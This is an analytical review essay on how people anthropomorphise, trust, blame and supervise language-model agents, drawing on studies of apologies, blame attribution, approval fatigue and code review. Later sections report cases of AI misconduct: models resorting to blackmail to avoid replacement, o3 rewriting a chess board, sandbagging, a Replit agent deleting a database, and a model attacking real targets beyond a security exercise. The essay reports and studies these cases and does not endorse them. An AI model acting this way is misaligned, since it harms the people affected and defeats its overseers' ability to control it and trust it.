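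Operators can test an agent's explanation of a failure. If the explanation for a deletion is an ambiguous instruction, they can clarify the instruction and run the job several times on a copy of the data. If the deletions continue, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. An explanation like "I panicked" is harder to test because it doesn't specify what would have prevented the error.

### Which apologies people prefer

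*Who's Sorry Now* studied how people reacted to different chatbot errors and to three kinds of apology. Its 162 participants watched a fictional user deal with a chatbot that gave the wrong time for a booking, suggested stereotypically female careers, or cited an article that did not exist. A *rote* apology consisted of "I'm sorry", an *explanatory* one added a cause, and an *empathic* one described the effect on the user. Participants chose between two apologies, each followed by the same correct answer.

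| Error | Preferred apology |
|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, with no clear difference between the other two |
| Invented article | No clear preference |

Explanatory apologies were the most popular overall. About half the people who chose one said they appreciated the explanation, while 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. People with a stronger wish to understand and control chatbots were more likely to choose these apologies, as effectance motivation theory would predict.

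However, the researchers invented both the errors and the explanations. Participants could not check whether a time-zone mix-up had caused the wrong booking time, so the experiment shows that people like being given a cause, whether or not it is true.

Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot again after the wrong booking time than after the biased advice or the invented article, with no significant difference between the last two. The paper calls this an intention to reuse the chatbot, but participants were asked whether they would trust it to answer correctly next time. A separate score, which combined anger with refusal to use the chatbot again, did not differ significantly between the errors. Participants gave these ratings for each error, not for each apology, so the ratings can't show whether any apology restored trust.

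In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 participants chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the claim. All three corrected people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere.

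Some participants attributed this to Drew's character. One wrote that Drew's willingness to check and correct its own statements "makes him appear more honest". The researchers had planned both the error and the correction. A chatbot that regularly finds its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that never does, but a single correction is little evidence of how many other mistakes it has missed.

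### Whether human-likeness softens the reaction to errors

Earlier research on other systems has reached two different conclusions about how people treat a human-like system that fails. In *Almost human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) had people take advice from a computer, an avatar or a human as the advice gradually got worse. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially under greater uncertainty. One explanation is that people expect humans to make mistakes and so forgive them more readily. When the advisers made human-like attempts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

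A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, found little evidence of this effect. Sixty people guessed the meanings of foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice went from 100% correct to 0% correct. Trust declined differently for the four advisers, but none clearly kept people's trust.

*Blame the Bot* (2022), a study of customer-service chatbots by Cammy Crolic and colleagues, found that customers who were angry when they started a chat were less satisfied when the chatbot was more human-like, and thought worse of the company. Other customers did not react this way. Crolic and colleagues attribute this to raised expectations, since a human-like chatbot seems more capable and so disappoints people more. The study doesn't show that human-likeness makes calm people angry after an error.

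Both findings can be true, because one group watched advice slowly get worse and the other wanted a problem solved at once. Someone who trusts a humanlike adviser more than a computer after ten mistakes might still be furious with the adviser over a lost refund.

Neither study tested current language models. Sen and Lee used one for small talk, but every participant met the same friendly Drew, so they could not compare a human-like chatbot with a plain one. In the experiment with the fictitious model Theta, people who had first seen the video about models as machines agreed less often with Theta's self-contradictory answers. This is a small hint that people lose trust more slowly in human-like systems, but it could equally reflect what the video taught them about how models work.

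Apologies don't work reliably for robots either. A review cited in *When Robots Say No* (2025) found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. The best response may also depend on how human-like the machine is. *Who's Sorry Now* cites research by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents when they blamed outside causes. A designer who chose explanations on this basis could win back trust with a false one.

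### Who gets the blame

Someone who accepts that an agent panicked may also hold it responsible. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for moral violations based on real incidents. In one, software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. On average, people gave the AI 8% of the responsibility, its programmers 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. People who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much mind it had gave it about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

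The shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so more blame for the AI meant less for someone else. Joo then ran two experiments that varied whether the AI had human details, such as a name, a dog and a favourite film. In at least the first, people rated each party's fault separately. Joo concludes that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it, but is more cautious about whether they then blame the company less.

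The AI's freedom to choose its actions also affects how much people blame it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, people rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, when the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user.

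Carro and Lagnado also added a developer that had ignored its own security tests or failed to run them. People considered it a major cause of the harm in both cases. Mentioning the developer reduced the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. People can therefore blame an AI heavily and still hold its developer responsible, at least when they know what the developer did wrong.

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay compensation, so courts have to assign the blame for its failures to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as the loss of business data. About 36% assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame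 the company that had supplied it.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Three jurors had started with identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript, but reassigned the AI's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
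| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the company that deployed it. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third gave the victim and the user more than a proportional split would have, and gave the company less than it had before. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. In 27%, they received more than a proportional split would have given them. In a real trial, a victim with 25% of the fault could lose a quarter of the compensation, or all of it in states that deny compensation to a victim who is partly at fault.

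Anthropomorphism probably explains little of this. Nguyen and colleagues found that jurors who saw more agency or feeling in the AI systems they used every day assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the case, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 that could be due to chance. Joo found a stronger link, which may be because Joo asked about the system that had done the harm.

When the cause of a failure is unclear, people may blame a machine less if they think it is intelligent. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), 48 people played a money game with a human, a robot and a computer, and won less than they had been led to expect. Those who thought the robot was better at planning were less likely to see it as the cause of their low winnings, although it chose its moves in random order. Those who thought it was more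 capable of feeling held it more responsible. The study found neither link for the computer. If the first result applies to language models, an operator who thinks an agent is clever may look for the fault in their own instructions.

Companies can benefit when people blame the machine. Parker Molloy, a writer whom Ball quotes, calls the human framing of Grok "a gift to tech companies" that would rather not answer for their products. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) uses the term *agency laundering* for attempts by people or companies to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for. It cites Air Canada, which tried to do this with its chatbot. A ruling held the airline as responsible for the accuracy of what the chatbot told customers as for the content of its website.

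## How people supervise language-model agents at work

Most participants in the experiments so far were volunteers with little at stake. A doctor who consults a model, or a programmer who reviews an agent's code, has professional training and is expected to catch its mistakes. That could make them harder to mislead, but they also have to check far more output, often in a hurry.

### Automation bias and complacency

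Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before language models existed. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, the tendency to rely on automation, from automation bias, the tendency to adopt its advice without verifying it. They explained both by how people allocate their attention.

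The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that people make with AI systems. They overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. A programmer supervising an agent might miss a security hole that the agent didn't mention, or approve a deletion that it wrongly recommended.

People can make either mistake without anthropomorphizing the agent. A pilot who stops watching the fuel gauge because the warning light has always worked doesn't think the light has a mind. But anthropomorphism and these mistakes could reinforce each other. An operator who thinks of an agent as a trusted colleague may expect it to admit doubts and test its work before handing it over, as a good colleague would. When the agent reports no problems, the operator has two reasons not to check: the last 50 jobs were fine, and a good colleague would have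 mentioned any problem.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If only attention matters, how closely operators check an agent's work should depend on their workload and the agent's past reliability, not on whether it has a name and a chatty manner. If operators also rely on the agent as they would on a colleague, those who see it as more human should check it less, even when it is no more reliable.

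### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 did it more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

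Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently rather than less, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this conclusion some support. But experienced users didn't interrupt the agent in about 91% of their turns, and the data don't show how many of those turns contained an error. The difference between experienced and less experienced users may also exist partly because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

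Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks take more steps, so people may supervise the work that is hardest to judge less closely than the rest.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that tested whether people notice a dangerous action when an agent asks them to approve it. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

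Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. However, they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

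Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of judgment. Still, users' beliefs about the agent's mind can't easily explain such a large gap, because the same agent produces both the plans and the requests. A simpler explanation is that users get many requests and each one seems to matter little.

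### Reviewing an agent's code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The developers reached the target ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

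| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 a year later. At the rates in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

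Individual reviewers were no less careful than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. A shortage of time would explain this pattern at least as well as growing trust.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss some defects and maintenance problems. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, so less review could leave more faults unnoticed. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending, so other firms may have had different results.

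Human review has similarly declined in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, received no review. Other AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. When people got involved, they often told the agent what to do next rather than assessing its work.

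However, reviewers may put more effort into the AI-written code they do examine. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance.

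Programmers also report being warier of agents than of people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Reviewers with many changes waiting may not do what they reported, so a team can distrust AI-written code and still let a third of it through without human review.

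### Doctors and planted errors

The field studies don't show how often people accept wrong output, because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. A randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan avoided this problem by planting errors. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

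*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice from a language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the drop in score on those cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

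The trial shows that bad advice led to worse diagnoses than good advice, even among doctors trained to be critical of it. But it had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the gap was automation bias. Correct advice would raise the score of a doctor who would have missed the diagnosis alone, and wrong advice would not, so a gap would appear even if no doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to record each doctor's diagnosis before the doctor saw the advice.

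A follow-up trial with 72 doctors used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation. So some doctors who didn't see this information could probably have done better if they had known which recommendations to check.

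Doctors can also use a model too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that giving doctors access to a language model did not significantly improve their reasoning. If a hospital responded to the Pakistani trial by telling its doctors to distrust all model advice, it might prevent some errors and cause others.

### Expertise, workload and the cost of checking

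Expertise can mean knowledge of the subject, knowledge of AI or long experience with a particular agent. Knowledge of AI helped people in the study by Yazan and colleagues, but the doctors could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of AI training. Long experience with an agent can teach operators where it tends to fail, but it can also lead them to take shortcuts and miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

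Knowledge of the subject helps most when the operator keeps using it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work they have to take over when it fails, an "irony of automation". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code, the skills they would need to supervise an agent. Because these developers were learning something new, the experiments don't show that experts lose skills at the same rate.

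People with heavy workloads have less attention to give each decision. Mitchell and colleagues call it *approval fatigue* when people answer so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. The fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers looks like an example, although those who got through more than 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. In some workplaces, people can no longer realistically read everything. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

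The effort of checking matters even when people have time. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Rahman and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Telling them that a human or an AI had written the revision made no clear difference.

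### Over-trust or a sensible response

People may be checking agents less as a reasonable response to the agents' improvement. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A manager would likewise waste time by checking an improving employee's work as often as at the start.

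Overall acceptance can't tell us whether an operator is over-trusting an agent or responding sensibly to its improvement, because it depends on both the agent and the operator:

$$\text{acceptance} = (1 - e)\,a_{\text{right}} + e\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and the two *a* terms are the shares of right and wrong outputs that the operator accepts. In the made-up example below, the operator always accepts 95% of the right outputs.

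| Situation | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs accepted | Overall acceptance | Errors let through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 40% | 84% | 80 |
| Better agent, same care | 5% | 40% | 92% | 20 |
| Same agent, less care | 20% | 81% | 92% | 162 |
| Better agent, less care | 5% | 81% | 94% | about 40 |

Acceptance can rise from 84% to 92% because the agent has improved or because the operator has become careless. The number of errors the operator lets through falls to a quarter of its earlier level if the agent has improved, but doubles if the operator has become careless. To tell which has happened, a researcher has to know how often the operator accepts wrong outputs.

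In the last row, the operator has become less careful, yet fewer errors get through than at the start. This trade-off may be acceptable if errors are easy to fix, but may not be if a single error can delete a customer database, as in the Replit incident. A researcher therefore also needs to know how often the agent is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

The same reasoning applies to the testers who approved dangerous commands. A simple rule estimates the risk of something that has not happened in *n* tries as 1/(*n* + 2), which gives about 8% after 10 safe requests and 2% after 50. It is reasonable to read less carefully to the extent that the risk falls. But if reading a request takes five seconds and missing a dangerous one wastes an hour, reading is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 0.14%. An operator who could lose real data should therefore still read the request after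 50 safe ones. For a tester with nothing to lose, approving requests without reading them may have been sensible.

In the experiments with known errors, people accept many of the errors, which is hard to explain by reliability alone. But each experiment covers a short period, so it can't show whether acceptance of errors has risen as agents have improved. The field studies cover months or years but don't record which accepted outputs were wrong. A company could combine the two approaches by occasionally inserting harmless errors into its review queue and tracking how many its reviewers catch from one year to the next.

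### Agents as colleagues

Programmers' accounts of how they review code suggest that they want a responsible person behind an agent, not that they treat the agent as a colleague. The practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they relied less on the author's track record when the author was an AI, and more on the expertise of the person who had prompted it. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29% of them to pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one.

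Social impressions affect code review. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied the code author's job title and whether the author was said to have used AI. The job title biased ratings, but the AI disclosure did not. An operator who regards an agent as a senior engineer might also review its work differently, but the experiment didn't test this because every author was presented as human.

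Researchers who study human-like design have mostly measured trust and willingness to delegate. Three studies at Clemson University varied how human-like language-model agents were, including their faces, their movements and whether their replies took account of the user's beliefs and feelings. Human-like features generally increased trust, but in one study the most and least human-like combinations both lowered it. In another, people were more hesitant to delegate risky tasks. Participants were also more inclined to see an animated agent as a collaborative partner when its expressions were more lifelike.

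This last result comes closest to the idea of an agent as a trusted colleague, but people who want Sam as a partner could still check Sam's work. Having a body can also make an agent seem less competent. *To Embody or Not* (2025) found this when participants worked through survival scenarios with agents based on the same model, one of which had no body.

Hurtado-da Silva (2026), in *LLM-Supported Knowledge Work*, ran an experiment with 161 people to test how human-like design affects perceived trustworthiness. The design made the model seem more trustworthy only to the extent that participants saw it as human-like. This supports a link between anthropomorphism and trust in a work setting. But the experiment varied only the design, not the impression of human-likeness, so people who already trusted the model may have rated it higher on both human-likeness and trustworthiness.

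The table shows which of the main studies measured anthropomorphism and which measured how people responded to known errors.

| Study | People | Known errors | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code usage (Anthropic) | Users of the agent | No | No |
| Dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 paid testers | Yes | No |
| Diagnosis trial | 44 doctors | Yes | No |
| Output and review (He, Agarwal and colleagues) | 802 developers | No | No |
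| Human-like agents at Clemson | Study participants | No | Yes |
| Trust in knowledge work (Hurtado-da Silva) | 161 participants | No | Yes |

None of these studies measured both projection and over-trust, so the link between them among professionals is mostly an inference from experiments with ordinary users, such as the quiz in which people who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took more of its advice. Workload and the effort of checking have more direct support as explanations for over-trust. A direct test would give groups of professionals equally reliable agents that differ in how human they seem, plant errors in every agent's work, and count how many errors each group accepts.

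## Whether it is a mistake to explain models by human motives

An operator who treats an agent as a colleague is using knowledge of people to predict a machine. People who did this when guessing how GPT-4o would divide money predicted badly. But researchers disagree about whether explaining language models by human motives is a mistake in general, and some do it deliberately in their own work.

### How human analogies can narrow research

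*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) argues that human analogies limit what researchers try. The concept behind a word borrowed from human psychology influences which questions researchers ask, and those questions determine their methods. For example, a model produces false statements the same way it produces true ones, but "hallucination" implies that it normally perceives the facts and has briefly failed to. A developer who thinks of excessive agreement as servility may prompt the model to be more independent and never look for the cause in its training.

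Critics of explaining models by human motives have their best example in testing. Developers often test models with exams written for people, which can miss mistakes that people don't make. Tom McCoy and colleagues started instead from the fact that models are trained to predict the next token, and asked what errors this would cause. They expected models to do worse on tasks and wordings that are rare in the training text, and found such failures even in o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. An examiner who thought of the model as a clever student would have had little reason to look for these failures.

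Ibrahim and Cheng also measured how often researchers describe systems in human terms, using more than 200,000 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024. A program hid the system's name in each sentence and estimated which pronouns would fit the gap:

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(\text{human pronoun})}{P(\text{non-human pronoun})}$$

A score above 0 means that "he" or "she" fits better than "it". Among abstracts that mentioned language models, the share with at least one sentence scoring above 0 rose from just over 40% to 48% in two years. The wording is common, but these figures can't show that it held research back. A researcher can write that a model "knows" something and still use methods with no human counterpart. Ibrahim and Cheng acknowledge that human analogies have also helped, such as by inspiring step-by-step prompting. They want researchers to look beyond the analogies without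 giving them up.

### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of research on *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The paper compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The most famous of these apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a compound word, but she could have been signing "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language, recorded every interaction and counted the signs. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange, as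 one would expect if he had learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories, and claims about mental states that go beyond the findings. Their clearest example is a study of *sandbagging*, where a model hides its abilities. The researchers told a model to answer questions wrongly if the right answers might provide dangerous information, and it did. They concluded that people who evaluate models must watch for sandbagging. But the result is equally consistent with models' tendency to follow instructions.

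They also propose a control for studies that instruct a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. Models sometimes continue the task, which can look like a wish to survive. In the control, an experimenter would tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If its choice of dessert is just as inconsistent, the inconsistency in the shutdown study is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

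This criticism concerns the evidence for motives more than the danger. Conflicting instructions may explain why a model disables a safety control, but the control is still disabled. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and say they want stricter experiments because they take the risk seriously. They also accept some findings, agreeing that OpenAI's o3 was hacking when it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games in one chess study. They object that the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones.

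### Agentic projection

Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, traces the problem to language. Costa draws on the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought that grammar misleads people into imagining a doer behind every deed. For example, "lightning flashes" seems to describe a thing that performs an action, although there is only the flash. Freire and colleagues make a related point about the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", which puts ChatGPT in the position of a speaker.

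Costa argues that AI safety researchers build this imagined doer into their experiments. They call a language model with tools an "agent", which presupposes agency, and then "discover" agency in the results, a practice Costa calls *agentic projection*. Costa's main example is a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model played Alex, a company's agent. In some runs, models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic compared such a model to a trusted employee who turns against the company. Summerfield and colleagues add that Anthropic acknowledged in the study's published supplement that the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

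Costa's second case is Claudius, a Claude model that ran a small shop and once told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Costa concludes that the main risk comes from incoherent systems combined with people's projections onto them, not from any emerging agency.

The warning about "agent" is useful, because researchers can easily assume what they set out to test. But grammar can't be the only reason people see minds in machines. In the gadget experiments by Waytz and colleagues, the predictable and unpredictable devices were both the subjects of active sentences, yet people saw more mind in the unpredictable ones. Costa also objects that Anthropic trains Claude to behave as an ideal person would. If that training works, though, knowledge of people should become more useful for predicting what Claude does.

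### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way to explain a machine in human terms without first settling whether it has a mind. Freire and colleagues summarise it as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because this is the most effective way to predict and explain what some systems do. Someone playing against a chess computer can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its strongest move. This works much better than following the electrical activity in its circuits, and the player doesn't have to believe that the computer enjoys winning.

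The stance does not require the goals to be typically human. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants based their guesses about GPT-4o's gifts on what people would give, and guessed far too low. Someone who treated the model as wanting to split everything evenly would have come within one token of its actual average. Both predictions attribute a goal to the model, but only the first relies on social projection.

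Summerfield and colleagues use Dennett's term "intentional stance" for a tendency that leads scientists and the public to overestimate animals and machines. This conflicts less with Dennett's view than it seems to, because a strategy that predicts well in one setting can become a bad habit in another. Operators can't tell which setting they are in from their sense of understanding the machine, since describing it in human terms can produce that sense.

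Long, coherent conversations don't settle the matter either. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate over a long conversation, and that even a consistent performance doesn't show that users are right about what produces it. A better performance could just strengthen the ELIZA effect.

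### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect that explanations based on human motives will often predict what models do. In its example, a model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what both characters know and want. Training on huge amounts of human writing therefore teaches it to simulate many kinds of character. Further training then refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant", which is the character users mostly deal with.

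Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, distinguish the Assistant from the language model that simulates it. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

The persona account helps explain an odd result called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. According to the account, training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would write the replies it is trained on. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs may well be malicious, so the Assistant becomes more malicious in general.

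If the persona account is right, changing the request should change the result, because someone who writes insecure code when a user asks for it is only following instructions. When researchers trained a model on the same code but with prompts that requested it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. An explanation based only on the code would have predicted the same outcome both times. However, these results were already known when Marks and colleagues wrote, so the persona account explained them but did not predict them.

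Studies of models' internal activity also support it. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind, and was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. The misbehaviour increased when they strengthened the pattern and decreased when they weakened it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* likewise describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than those that develop later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

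Even if models imitate characters from their training text, human psychology is only a partial guide to their behavior, because those characters include fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as "making paperclips", which is standard in stories about AI takeovers. Knowing those stories would have helped someone predict this answer in a way that knowing about people would not.

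Models make some mistakes that no plausible character would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model can fail to portray a character properly, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a reliable chemist. This is reasonable, but their account is hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and strange behaviour counts as a failed portrayal. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports the account, and they are unsure how complete the account is.

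### Emotional language and experience

Models often write as if they had emotions. Claude models express distress after repeated requests for harmful material and joy after solving a difficult programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly reward such language. They think the language appears because the model predicts that a person in the Assistant's position would express emotion.

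If panicked text tends to accompany bad decisions, an operator who sees it has a reason to pause the agent and check its work. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" was much less useful, because it came after the damage, in reply to a user who was demanding an explanation.

The link between panicked text and bad decisions has at least two possible explanations. The text may make the decisions worse, or a difficult position in the game may cause both. Researchers can test which is right by changing the model's internal pattern linked to an emotion while keeping the task the same, as they have done with patterns linked to character traits. If the decisions got worse, the pattern would be more than a by-product of difficulty.

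Even that result would show only that something inside the model affects its behaviour somewhat as panic affects a person's, not that the model feels anything. Marks and colleagues also separate function from experience. They call it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences, and argue that a model could simulate a resentful Assistant, and so act resentfully, whether or not it experiences resentment. In the psychologists' terms, good predictions can justify attributing some kinds of agency to a model without justifying claims about experience.

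### A test of what a model "thought"

A security incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to test a motive-based explanation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a practice exercise with internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

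The model's reasoning described the people it targeted as simulated. This suggests the fairly innocent explanation that it attacked because it thought no real person was affected. If so, it should stop when it learns that the target is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. They restarted the model just before the attack, using a summary of its earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions the model continued the attack in every run.

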